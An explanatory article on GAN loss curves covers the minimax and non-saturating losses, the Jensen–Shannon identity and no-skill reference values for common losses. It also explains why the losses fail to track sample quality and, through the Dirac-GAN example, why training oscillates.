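# GAN loss curves: what discriminator and generator losses reveal about training, and how to choose a model

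## What do the two losses in a GAN measure?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method that produces new data, most often images, by training two neural networks against each other. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014. The generator turns a list of random numbers (the latent vector) into a sample, such as a picture of a face. The discriminator scores how likely a sample is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate real samples from generated ones, and the generator to produce samples that the discriminator scores as real. Each network has its own loss, the number that its training is meant to reduce, and training software usually plots both as curves.

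GANs are still used for image generation, mainly because they are fast. The generator produces an image in a single pass, while diffusion models refine one over many passes. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) presents a simplified GAN that compared favorably with diffusion models on standard image datasets.

### One training step

In *DCGAN Tutorial*, an official lesson for the PyTorch programming library, Inkawhich (2018) trains a GAN on photographs of celebrities. At each step, the discriminator takes a batch of 128 photographs and gives each one a probability of being real. The generator then turns 128 latent vectors, each made of 100 random numbers, into pictures, and the discriminator scores those as well. The program uses both sets of scores to compute the discriminator's loss, which is the cross-entropy, the standard loss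 for a classifier with two classes. Photographs have the label 1 and generated pictures have the label 0, so the loss is small when photographs score near 1 and generated pictures near 0. The program then adjusts the discriminator's weights slightly to lower this loss, without changing the generator.

Next, the updated discriminator scores the same 128 generated pictures again, and this time the program computes the cross-entropy with the label 1, as though the pictures were real. It then adjusts only the generator's weights to lower that cross-entropy.

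Inkawhich's log prints the average score of the generated pictures before and after the discriminator's update, and the gap can be large. At one step in the last pass through the data, the average fell from 0.75 to 0.0055, and the generator's loss was 5.72. The pictures were the same both times, so a single update to the discriminator was enough to make a batch that had mostly passed as real almost never do so.

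### The objective and its two generator losses

The original formulation puts both networks into a single expression:

$$V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the real data, $z$ is a latent vector, $G(z)$ is the sample the generator makes from it, $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample is real, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. Logarithms are natural throughout. Training the discriminator raises $V$ and training the generator lowers it, hence the name "minimax". The discriminator's loss is $-V$, which is the cross-entropy from the step above.

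Only the second term depends on the generator, so in the strict minimax version the generator's loss is $\log(1-D(G(z)))$. This rarely works well. Goodfellow (2017) explains in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that when the discriminator confidently rejects generated samples, the generator's gradient, the signal for which way to move its weights, vanishes. The discriminator computes a raw score $s$ and converts it to a probability $D=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $s$ is $-D$, so a sample with $D=0.01$ passes back a signal of size 0.01. The usual replacement is the non-saturating loss, $-\log D(G(z))$. Its slope is $-(1-D)$, so the same sample passes back a signal of size 0.99. Goodfellow's only justification for the swap is that each network should have a strong gradient when it is losing.

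Switching to the non-saturating loss changes how to read the curves. In the minimax game, the generator's loss is the discriminator's with the sign flipped, so either curve determines the other. This is no longer true with the non-saturating loss, because the game is not zero-sum.

### What a perfect discriminator would measure

Suppose the generator stands still while the discriminator trains to perfection. Write $p_{\text{gen}}$ for the distribution of generated samples. At any point $x$, the discriminator's output contributes

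$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1-D(x))$$

to $V$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives $p_{\text{data}}/D=p_{\text{gen}}/(1-D)$, and so the best discriminator is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}.$$

If real and generated samples arrive in equal numbers, this is the fraction of samples at $x$ that are real. Cohen and Giryes (2022), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, substitute it back into the objective. The substitution needs one tool, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log (p/q)]$, which measures how far $q$ departs from $p$. Let $m=(p_{\text{data}}+p_{\text{gen}})/2$ be the even mixture of the two distributions. Then $D^*=p_{\text{data}}/2m$ and $1-D^*=p_{\text{gen}}/2m$, each logarithm sheds a $\log 2$, and

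$$V(D^*,G)=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gen}}\,\|\,m)-2\log 2=2\,\mathrm{JSD}-2\log 2.$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of those two KL terms. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to $\log 2\approx 0.693$ for distributions that do not overlap. For a fixed generator, the discriminator's lowest possible loss is therefore $2\log 2-2\,\mathrm{JSD}$, which is 1.386 when the generator matches the data perfectly and 0 when the two distributions do not overlap.

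An actual discriminator is worse than $D^*$, so its expected loss is above the minimum, and $\log 2$ minus half the loss is only a lower bound on the divergence. Inkawhich's log ends with a discriminator loss of 0.57, which would put the JSD at 0.41 or more. However, a single batch gives a noisy estimate, and a discriminator that has overfitted its training photographs has a lower loss on them than on new ones. The identity also doesn't guarantee that training will converge. As Goodfellow notes, the convergence proof assumes that training changes the functions $D$ and $G$ directly, but in practice it changes the weights of networks.

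Cohen and Giryes show that with the optimal discriminator $D^*$ in place, the non-saturating loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gen}}\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})-2\,\mathrm{JSD}$, plus terms that stay constant during the generator's update. That KL term is large when the generator makes things the data lack, and small when it only leaves out things the data contain. They conclude that the loss encourages mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample (modes) found in the data, such as a network trained on handwritten digits that draws only sixes. Goodfellow had already argued against this kind of explanation. GANs trained on the opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_{\text{gen}})$, which is large when the generator leaves out things the data contain, still produced only a small number of modes, so the training procedure is probably the cause.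 The evidence is pictures of samples rather than a count of modes, but it tests the claim directly, and the choice of divergence looks like a weak explanation by itself.

### The contrast with a classifier's loss

For an ordinary image classifier, a falling validation loss usually means the model is improving. The loss is computed on the same labeled examples, held back from training, at every epoch (one pass through the training data), so a loss of 0.3 is better than a loss of 0.5 whichever epochs they come from.

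The discriminator's loss depends on what the generator currently produces, and the generator's loss depends on how the discriminator currently scores that output, so neither loss is measured on a fixed set of examples. Goodfellow points out that the generator's loss does not refer directly to the training data; the generator learns about the data only through the discriminator. Goodfellow therefore treats a GAN as a game rather than an optimization problem. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of weight settings at which neither network can lower its own loss by changing only its own weights.

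Some GANs include a loss term with a fixed reference. TensorFlow's *pix2pix* tutorial trains a network to turn architectural label maps into pictures of building facades. Its generator loss includes the average absolute difference between each generated picture and the true one, multiplied by 100. That term should fall during training. The tutorial logs it separately from the adversarial term, which is sensible because the two are hard to distinguish in the total.

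### Reference values for the common losses

Each loss does have a reference value, which it takes when the discriminator has no skill and gives every sample the same score. This value depends on the loss. Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, drop the logarithms and penalize the squared distance between a score and a target label. In the Wasserstein loss, covered in a later section, the discriminator outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability and is usually called a critic. The hinge loss also uses a critic, and stops rewarding it once real samples score above 1 and generated ones below −1. The relativistic pairing loss that Huang and colleagues use scores each generated sample relative to a real one.

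In the table, $r$ is the score of a real sample and $f$ is the score of a generated (fake) one. Averages over the batch are implied.

| Loss | Discriminator's loss | No-skill value | Generator's loss | No-skill value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, summed | −log r − log(1 − f) | 1.386 | −log f | 0.693 |
| Cross-entropy, averaged | half of the above | 0.693 | −log f | 0.693 |
| Cross-entropy, strict minimax | −log r − log(1 − f) | 1.386 | log(1 − f) | −0.693 |
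| Least squares, labels 0 and 1 | ½(r − 1)² + ½f² | 0.25 | ½(f − 1)² | 0.125 |
| Least squares, labels −1 and 1 | ½(r − 1)² + ½(f + 1)² | 1 | ½f² | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − r) + max(0, 1 + f) | 2 | −f | none fixed |
| Wasserstein | f − r | 0 | −f | none fixed |
| Relativistic pairing | log(1 + exp(f − r)) | 0.693 | log(1 + exp(r − f)) | 0.693 |

The cross-entropy rows assume a shared score of 0.5, and the least-squares rows assume the midpoint between the two labels. These are the best constant scores for those losses. With the hinge loss, any shared score between −1 and 1 gives the critic a loss of 2. With the Wasserstein loss, adding any constant to all the critic's scores leaves its own loss unchanged but shifts the generator's loss by that constant. The generator's curve therefore has no fixed reference value under either the hinge or the Wasserstein loss.

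The logged loss in a least-squares GAN may also differ from the one the theory describes. Mao and colleagues prove that their objective minimizes a Pearson χ² divergence, another measure of difference between distributions, if the labels meet certain conditions. The labels −1 and 1 meet them when the generator's target is 0. They trained their own models with the labels 0 and 1, which do not meet the conditions, because the two versions performed about equally well.

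Conventions for signs and averages differ between code bases, and the differences are large enough to mislead. Goodfellow puts a factor of ½ on both losses, so the generator's reference point is 0.347. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) omits the ½ from the least-squares losses, which doubles the values in the table, and prints the least-squares generator loss with a stray minus sign. Inkawhich's text omits the minus signs that the code applies to the losses. Huang and colleagues write the objective so that the discriminator gains by giving generated samples higher scores than real ones. The difference that matters most in practice is in TensorFlow's tutorial, which recommends 0.69 as the reference point for both losses and treats a discriminator loss below it as better than chance. Its code sums the real and generated terms without halving them, so chance is 1.386,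 and a discriminator with a loss of 1.0 is already better than chance.

Training tricks also change the reference values for these losses. One-sided label smoothing replaces the label 1 for real samples with 0.9 to keep the discriminator's outputs less extreme. By Goodfellow's formula, the best output for a discriminator that can't tell real samples from generated ones is then 0.45, which gives a summed discriminator loss of 1.376 and a generator loss of 0.799. The same pair of networks would also give different curves depending on when the generator's loss is computed. Inkawhich computes it after the discriminator's update, and TensorFlow computes it before.

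The discriminator's loss can also be near the no-skill value when the discriminator separates real images from generated ones well. At one early step in Inkawhich's run, the loss was 1.381, almost exactly the no-skill value, but the discriminator gave real photographs an average probability of 0.37 and generated ones 0.009. The loss was high only because the discriminator scored the real photographs too low.

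### Runs, failures and FID

A run is one complete training of a model with one seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights, the order of the data and the latent vectors. Inkawhich sets the seed to 999 and also has to switch PyTorch to deterministic algorithms to make the results repeatable. A checkpoint is a copy of the networks saved during a run. TensorFlow's tutorial saves one every 5,000 steps over 40,000 steps, then loads the last without comparing it with the others.

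Mode collapse and training collapse are different failures. Mode collapse, described above, can happen in a run that looks perfectly stable. Training collapse is a sudden breakdown of the run, after which the samples are useless. Researchers use the term mode dropping when the generator misses some kinds of sample but still produces many others. Huang and colleagues tried four versions of the loss on Stacked MNIST, a data set with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. Two diverged early in training, one trained stably but covered only 693 of the 1,000 kinds, and the fourth covered them all.

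Counting modes is possible only where somebody has defined them, so image researchers mostly rely on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, one feeds a set of real images and a set of generated images through Inception, an image classifier trained beforehand, and takes the activations of one of its layers as features. The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features summarize each set, and the score is the distance between two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with those parameters:

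$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{gen}}\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_{\text{real}}+\Sigma_{\text{gen}}-2(\Sigma_{\text{real}}\Sigma_{\text{gen}})^{1/2}\right)$$

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. On 256-pixel photographs of faces, Huang and colleagues reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, an older GAN of the same size. Unlike either loss, FID does not depend on the discriminator, and the real images can stay the same for every checkpoint and run. Lucic and colleagues found FID extremely sensitive to missing classes, though a GAN that had stored its training images would score perfectly. In practice, a model that doesn't copy its training images cannot reach zero. With 10,000 samples, Lucic and colleagues estimated the best achievable FID at about 5.2 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and about 1.3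 on handwritten digits.

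## Why can the losses improve while the samples get worse?

Each network's loss measures how well it does against the other network, which changes at every step. A generator loss of 1.2 at step 10,000 and one of 1.0 at step 20,000 are therefore measured against different discriminators. The generator's loss falls when its samples get better, but it also falls when the discriminator gets worse. It rises when the samples get worse, and also when they improve but the discriminator improves faster. You can't tell these cases apart from the curve alone. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (Sidheekh, Aimen et al., 2020) gives this dependence on the other network as the main reason GAN losses are hard to interpret, ahead of the randomness of training.

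A single discriminator update can change the generator loss a lot. At one step in Inkawhich's log, an update sharply lowered the discriminator's score for an unchanged batch. The generator loss logged after that update was 5.72, and it would almost certainly have been far lower if computed just before. Comparing generator losses between runs has the same problem, because each run trains its own discriminator. If run A ends with a lower generator loss than run B, run A may have a better generator or a weaker discriminator.

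### An example with two modes

Suppose the data consist of two equally common kinds of sample, A and B. The generator makes perfect samples of A and never makes B, which is a plain case of mode collapse. Half of the real samples and all of the generated ones are A, so the best discriminator gives an A the probability $\tfrac12/(\tfrac12+1)=\tfrac13$ of being real. It gives a B the probability 1. The losses are then

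$$L_D=-\tfrac12\log\tfrac13-\tfrac12\log 1-\log\tfrac23\approx 0.955,\qquad L_G=-\log\tfrac13\approx 1.099.$$

Both losses differ from their no-skill values, which are 1.386 for the discriminator and 0.693 for the generator. Anyone who knew that the discriminator was optimal could also calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence from its loss of 0.955, as (1.386 − 0.955)/2, or about 0.216.

If the same generator is paired with a discriminator that outputs 0.5 for everything, perhaps because it is too small or has had too little training, the losses become 1.386 and 0.693. A perfect generator would get the same values against an optimal discriminator, but this generator's samples are still missing half of the data.

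Finally, suppose a different generator makes sharp, varied samples of both kinds, each with a faint flaw. A strong discriminator detects the flaw and scores real samples at 0.99 and generated ones at 0.01.

| Generator | Discriminator | Discriminator's loss | Generator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes only A | Always outputs 0.5 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| Makes only A | Optimal | 0.955 | 1.099 |
| Makes A and B, with a faint flaw | 99% confident | 0.02 | 4.6 |

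Ranking models by lowest generator loss puts the best generator last, and so does ranking them by how close their losses are to the "ideal" values.

*Generative Models* (2026) describes a version of this with handwritten digits. The generator draws only convincing 8s, the discriminator gives them a score of 0.5, and training stalls. The discriminator must be far from optimal to give that score. If the ten digits are equally common in the real data, 8s are ten times as frequent among the generated samples as among the real ones, so an optimal discriminator would give each 8 a 1/11 probability of being real. The losses would then be 0.335 for the discriminator and 2.398 for the generator. But each 8 looks right by itself, so a discriminator that judges images one at a time has to learn how common each digit is before it can penalize the collapse.

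Generators with faint flaws also occur in practice. *TequilaGAN* (Valle, Cai and Doshi, 2018) trained GANs on handwritten digits until the loss leveled off and the samples looked real. The paper then compared the brightness of individual pixels across 10,000 images from each source, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Measured against the training set, the statistic was 0.003 for real digits from the test set, 0.81 for a least-squares GAN and 0.70 for a Wasserstein GAN. Pixels in real digits take a fixed set of brightness levels, while generated pixels approach black and white smoothly. The paper did not train a discriminator on this difference, so it shows that the difference exists but not that discriminators use it.

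The flaw in their musical example matters because, they write, a trained ear can hear it. They trained a GAN on Bach chorales and counted transitions, from one set of notes to the next, that never occur in the training data. The generated chorales had 5,029 such transitions and the real test chorales had 429. A strong discriminator could reach a loss near 0 on both the digits and the chorales, although a viewer would notice nothing wrong with the digits.

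Recent applied papers still infer more from the curves than this example justifies. *Facial Recognition Leveraging Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) attributes a falling generator loss to increasingly realistic samples, without ruling out a weaker discriminator. *A Generative Deep Learning and Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Heat Transfer* (2025) reasonably attributes a rising generator loss to a stronger critic, but it also takes the steadiness of both curves as a sign that training avoided mode collapse. A collapsed generator facing a steady critic would also give smooth curves. The researchers also inspected the samples by eye.

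In *EmbeddGAN* (2026), the generator's loss is high when a second network separates real samples from generated ones well, so a low value is nominally good for the generator. But in training on small photographs, the loss fell to near zero around epoch 270, which the paper describes as a brief collapse. On photographs of faces, the loss drifted up from about 0.45–0.50 at epoch 25 to 0.55–0.60 at epoch 300, which the paper attributes to the second network pulling ahead. *Financial time series augmentation using transformer based GAN architecture* (2026) concludes that loss values can't show whether a GAN is converging, and uses external metrics to monitor training.

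### The perfect-discriminator argument

Always training the discriminator to its optimum doesn't fix this problem. Its loss would then be $2\log 2-2\,\mathrm{JSD}$, which would measure a real difference between the samples and the data. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains why this doesn't work. In practice, a discriminator trained until it converges reaches a loss of 0, as if the samples and the data had nothing in common.

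A generator that takes 100 latent numbers can vary its output in at most 100 independent directions, while a 64-by-64 color picture has 12,288 values. The pictures it can produce therefore form a thin surface that fills almost none of the space of all possible pictures. Arjovsky and Bottou prove this for networks built from the usual layers. For real data, they rely on earlier evidence that natural images also lie close to a thin surface, which is plausible because most arrangements of pixels don't look like a photograph.

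Two thin surfaces almost never coincide over a whole region. Two curves on a page usually cross at isolated points, and two sheets in a room cross along a line. Arjovsky and Bottou show that if two such surfaces are shifted randomly, however slightly, then with probability 1 they meet only in a set of lower dimension or not at all. If the real and generated samples are spread smoothly over their surfaces, the chance that a sample falls on the crossing is zero.

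So a perfect discriminator exists, one that outputs 1 on essentially all real samples and 0 on essentially all generated ones. Its loss is 0, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum of $\log 2$, and both KL divergences are infinite. These values don't depend on the distance between the surfaces that the real and generated samples lie on, so they are the same for a generator whose pictures are visually indistinguishable from photographs as for one that produces static.

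*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives a simple example. The real data are points spread evenly along a vertical line segment at horizontal position 0. The generator makes points along an identical segment at position $\theta$, and $\theta$ is its only weight. The divergence is $\log 2$ at both $\theta=5$ and $\theta=0.001$, and drops to 0 only when $\theta$ is exactly 0. Gradient descent on this divergence would never move the segment, because the slope is zero wherever $\theta \neq 0$. The paper proposes using the Wasserstein distance instead (covered in a later section), which equals $|\theta|$ here and so shrinks steadily as the segments approach each other.

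The generator's own training suffers as well. Around almost every generated sample, the perfect discriminator outputs a constant 0, so small changes to the picture don't change its score. Real discriminators are only close to perfect, and Arjovsky and Bottou put a bound on the signal that remains. If the discriminator's output and slope are within $\epsilon$ of the perfect one's, the gradient of the minimax generator loss is smaller than

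$$M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon},$$

where $M$ limits how strongly the samples respond to the generator's weights. With $\epsilon=0.01$ the bound is about $0.0101M$, and with $\epsilon=0.001$ it is about a tenth of that. The generator's loss approximates the divergence only when the discriminator is nearly optimal, and by then the generator gets almost no signal.

Arjovsky and Bottou tested the argument on a DCGAN, the convolutional type of GAN that Inkawhich's tutorial builds. They trained one for 1, 10 and 25 epochs, froze the generator each time, and trained a new discriminator from scratch against it. Each time, the discriminator's loss quickly went toward 0 and its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations. This happened even with the generator from epoch 25, whose samples they call remarkably good. The gradient of the minimax loss also shrank quickly, in the best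 case by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 discriminator iterations. The loss of a well-trained discriminator therefore didn't distinguish the generator from epoch 1 from the one from epoch 25. The test covers only one architecture, and the discriminators may have separated real from generated images partly by memorizing the training photographs.

### Instability under the non-saturating loss

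The non-saturating loss was meant to keep the generator's gradient from vanishing, but Arjovsky and Bottou find that it can make the generator's updates unstable. The gradient of $-\log D$ is $-\nabla D/D$. When the discriminator is nearly perfect, $\nabla D$ and $D$ are both close to 0 at the generated samples, so the gradient is a ratio of two small errors. If the errors are independent Gaussian noise centered on zero, the ratio has a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails and no finite variance. Some updates would then be enormous, and the updates would have no consistent direction.

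The paper acknowledges that assuming independent errors is too strong, so it also measures the gradients in its frozen-generator experiment. As the new discriminator trained, the gradients of the non-saturating loss grew quickly and became noisier, except when the DCGAN had already converged. Generator updates using these gradients clearly lowered sample quality.

They also point out that the formula for this loss, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gen}}\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})-2\,\mathrm{JSD}$, subtracts the JSD term, so part of each update pushes the two distributions apart.

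### What the curves looked like in practice

*Wasserstein GAN* shows this mismatch in GANs trained with the non-saturating loss on 64-by-64 photographs of bedrooms. It plots $\log 2-L_D/2$, the lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence that follows from the discriminator's loss. With a DCGAN generator, the samples improved while this estimate stayed flat or rose. The estimate was often very close to its maximum of 0.69, which means the discriminator's loss was near 0. The estimate also rose with a simpler, fully connected generator. When both networks were fully connected, it went up and down regardless of sample quality.

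The generator's loss was no more informative, since it rose for the DCGAN generator too, even as its samples improved. An estimated divergence near $\log 2$ accompanied meaningful pictures in some cases and a collapse to a single nonsensical image in others.

This evidence is limited because the plots come from a few architectures, the samples were judged by eye, and the paper was promoting a competing method. Still, one run is enough to show that samples can improve while the estimated divergence rises, though the plots don't show how often that happens.

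According to the original paper, two of these plots show the discriminator's loss and the generator's loss under the same training procedure, which used the non-saturating loss throughout. The failure therefore can't be blamed on the minimax loss, which few people use. Cohen and Giryes reprint the plots as though one came from the minimax generator loss and the other from the non-saturating one.

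Sidheekh and colleagues trained a GAN on RING, a toy data set of point clusters in a plane, where it is easy to see whether a run has worked. They changed the learning rates and the order of updates to produce convergence, mode collapse and divergence. When training converged, the discriminator's loss fell and the generator's rose before both leveled off. The curves behaved similarly under stable mode collapse and under divergence. The average loss was much lower in divergence than in convergence, so choosing the setting with the lowest losses would have meant choosing a failed run. Sidheekh and colleagues use these illustrative runs on a simple problem to motivate the duality gap, a measure from game theory that a later section covers.

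### Does a GAN have to reduce a divergence?

GANs can learn even when the Jensen–Shannon divergence is stuck at its maximum and its gradient is zero. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) argue in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* that this is possible because the divergence describes only the end point of the game, where it reaches its minimum. A GAN can get there by many routes, and most of them don't reduce the divergence at every step.

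They also argue that many criticisms of "standard" GANs apply only to the minimax loss. Suppose the real data and the generated samples follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 and 10 respectively. The optimal discriminator's raw score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, which here is a straight line with a slope of −10. At the center of the generated samples, the discriminator's output is about $2\times10^{-22}$. The gradient of the minimax loss is the slope of the score times that output, which is too small to use. The gradient of the non-saturating loss is the slope times one minus the output, which is about 10 in size.

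This example works only because two bell curves overlap everywhere, if only slightly, while thin surfaces don't. Fedus and colleagues therefore ran the parallel-lines experiment from *Wasserstein GAN* on real networks. The data lay along a random line in a space of many dimensions, and the generator could produce only a line. The discriminator had one hidden layer and was updated five times per generator step, for 200,000 generator steps. The generated line moved onto the real one, even when the two started out parallel. They note that one success is enough to refute the claim that the task is impossible.

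In their experiments, the plain non-saturating GAN could fit the data less well than versions with a gradient penalty when the number of dimensions rose and the learning rate stayed the same. A gradient penalty is an added loss term that limits how steeply the discriminator's score changes with its input. The plain version was also the variant most sensitive to its settings, across 1,000 runs per setting. Five discriminator updates per generator update caused no vanishing gradient, but 100 gave a bad fit. The bad fit at 100 updates agrees with Arjovsky and Bottou's finding that overtraining the discriminator spoils the non-saturating loss. Fedus and colleagues' criticism of the minimax loss applies better to the parallel-lines example than to Arjovsky and Bottou, who analyze the two losses separately.

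*A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (Franceschi, de Bézenac and colleagues, 2021) identifies the step that fails. A discriminator trains on finite sets of real and generated samples, which generally have no points in common. The divergence between the two sets is therefore constant whether or not the underlying surfaces overlap. A constant divergence gives the generator zero gradient only if one recalculates the best discriminator after every small change to the generator. Actual training holds the discriminator fixed during each generator update, so the generator follows the slope of that fixed function, which can be far from zero.

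In the parallel-lines example, suppose the discriminator outputs 0.01 on the generated line and 0.99 on the real one, and its raw score rises linearly from −4.6 to 4.6 in between. If the lines are 5 units apart, the non-saturating loss has a gradient of about 1.8, which pulls the generated line toward the data. The discriminator's loss is 0.02, and it would be the same if the lines were half a unit apart.

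However, the loss does not require the score to rise evenly, because it depends only on the discriminator's outputs at its training samples. Franceschi and colleagues prove that if the discriminator could be any function, the training problem would have either no best solution or infinitely many, which agree at the samples and can differ anywhere else. Some of those solutions have useful slopes and others have none. The kind a GAN gets depends on the discriminator's architecture and how it trains, so they model the discriminator as a very wide neural network and prove that its slope is then well defined.

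These results narrow what the perfect-discriminator account explains about learning. The account holds for the minimax loss, and it gives a valid reason not to overtrain the discriminator under the non-saturating loss, but it doesn't show that a GAN can't improve while its real and generated samples are separable. The results also strengthen the account's explanation of why the loss is a poor gauge of quality, because in the parallel-lines experiment the generated line moved all the way to the data while the true divergence stayed at $\log 2$.

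Fedus and colleagues also found that gradient penalties designed for other kinds of GAN helped the non-saturating GAN on both synthetic and real data. This suggests that some of the gains credited to a better divergence come from more stable training. The next section covers training dynamics, including how the two networks can circle each other instead of settling.

### The scale of the generator's loss is arbitrary

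*MonoFlow* (Yi, Zhu and Liu, 2023) gives another reason not to judge sample quality by the height of the generator's loss curve. It treats each generated sample as a particle. For the cross-entropy loss, the optimal discriminator's raw score $s$ at the particle's location is the logarithm of $p_{\text{data}}/p_{\text{gen}}$. Training the generator moves each particle in the direction that raises this score, toward places where real data are more common relative to generated samples. Any generator loss that decreases as the score rises moves the particle in the same direction and changes only the size of the step.

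Yi and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this movement continuously reduces $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gen}}\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$ until the distributions match. The proof requires the ratio of the two densities to exist and to be known exactly, which the thin-surface argument rules out for images. The practical prediction held up better when Yi and colleagues trained generators on photographs of faces, replacing the non-saturating loss with $-s$ or $-\operatorname{arcsinh}(s)$. The generators learned to produce faces with either loss.

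The table compares four such losses for a sample that the discriminator can't classify as real or generated ($D=0.5$) and for one that it scores at 0.01. The last column shows how strongly each loss weights the slope of the score at $D=0.01$.

| Generator's loss | Value at D = 0.5 | Value at D = 0.01 | Weight on the slope at D = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating, −log D | 0.693 | 4.605 | 0.99 |
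| Minimax, log(1 − D) | −0.693 | −0.010 | 0.01 |
| Raw score, −s | 0 | 4.595 | 1 |
| −arcsinh(s) | 0 | 2.230 | 0.21 |

All four losses push the second sample in the same direction, though the minimax loss does so with about a hundredth of the force.

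## Why is GAN training unstable?

Ordinary network training descends a fixed loss surface. If the steps are small enough, each one lowers the loss, so the weights can't return to a point they have left. In continuous time, the limit of infinitely small steps, the loss $L$ changes at the rate $-\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$, which is never positive.

A GAN follows two gradients at once. Write $\theta$ for the generator's weights and $\psi$ for the discriminator's. In the minimax game, the generator descends a shared objective $L$ while the discriminator climbs it, so $L$ changes at the rate

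$$\frac{dL}{dt}=-\lVert\nabla_\theta L\rVert^2+\lVert\nabla_\psi L\rVert^2,$$

which can have either sign. The weights can therefore come back to where they were, and they can circle an equilibrium forever without getting closer to it.

### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, demonstrate this with a GAN that has only two weights, which they call the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at the point 0. The generator ignores its latent vector and always outputs the number $\theta$. The discriminator gives a point $x$ the raw score $\psi x$. In their convention a high score means "generated", the reverse of the one used so far. The objective is

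$$L(\theta,\psi)=f(\psi\theta)+f(0),\qquad f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t}).$$

The term $f(0)$ comes from the real data, which score 0 for every value of $\psi$. The slope of $f$ is $f'(t)=1/(1+e^{t})$, which is always positive and equals ½ at $t=0$. The only equilibrium is $\theta=\psi=0$, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator is flat.

This is a simple case of the perfect-discriminator situation from the previous section. Unless $\theta$ is exactly 0, a steeper discriminator always has a lower loss, so no optimal discriminator exists. But the generator still gets a usable gradient, because the score has slope $\psi$.

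Descending $L$ in $\theta$ and climbing it in $\psi$ gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\psi f'(\theta\psi),\qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt}=\theta f'(\theta\psi),$$

and therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}(\theta^2+\psi^2)=-2\theta\psi f'(\theta\psi)+2\psi\theta f'(\theta\psi)=0.$$

The pair stays on a circle around the equilibrium, at whatever distance it started.

Actual training takes steps of a finite size $h$. If both networks update at the same moment, the cross terms cancel again but the squared steps remain:

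$$\theta_{k+1}^2+\psi_{k+1}^2=\left(1+h^2f'(\theta_k\psi_k)^2\right)(\theta_k^2+\psi_k^2).$$

So the pair spirals outward. With $h=0.1$ and weights close to the equilibrium, each step multiplies their squared distance from it by 1.0025. One full turn around the equilibrium takes about 126 steps, and the distance doubles in about 555 steps. With a smaller step size, the pair still spirals outward, but more slowly.

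### The loss over one lap

The discriminator's loss here is $-L=\log 2+\log(1+e^{-\theta\psi})$. It depends only on the product $\theta\psi$, so it equals its equilibrium value of 1.386 whenever either weight is 0. The table covers half a lap around a circle of radius 1 in continuous time. The other half has the same losses, with the signs of both weights flipped.

| Generator's position θ | Discriminator's slope ψ | Discriminator's loss |
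|---|---|---|
| 1 (farthest from the data) | 0 | 1.386 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.167 |
| 0 (on the data) | 1 | 1.386 |
| −0.71 | 0.71 | 1.667 |
| −1 (farthest from the data) | 0 | 1.386 |

When $\psi=0$, the discriminator gives every point the same score, and the generator is farthest from the data because $\theta^2+\psi^2$ is constant. The loss has the same value there as when the generator matches the data exactly. Its highest and lowest values both occur when the generator is 0.71 away from the data.

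The third row also shows why the pair doesn't settle. The discriminator's slope keeps growing as the generator approaches the data and is steepest when the generator reaches it, so the generator overshoots. The slope then shrinks and changes sign, and the process repeats in the other direction.

In this model, the size of the swings in the loss is more informative than its level. On a circle of radius 0.2, the loss would stay between 1.376 and 1.396.

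### Imaginary eigenvalues

To see whether training settles near an equilibrium, one linearizes the two updates there. The result is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each weight's velocity with respect to each weight. Its eigenvalues describe the motion nearby. A negative real part means that small deviations die out, a positive one means that they grow, and an imaginary part means that they rotate. For the Dirac-GAN, the Jacobian at the equilibrium is

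$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-f'(0)\\ f'(0)&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{with eigenvalues }\pm f'(0)\,i=\pm\tfrac12 i.$$

The real part is zero, so the motion is pure rotation. Gradient descent on a fixed loss can't rotate like this, because its Jacobian is minus the matrix of second derivatives, which is symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues. The GAN's Jacobian has off-diagonal entries of opposite sign because the two networks have opposite objectives.

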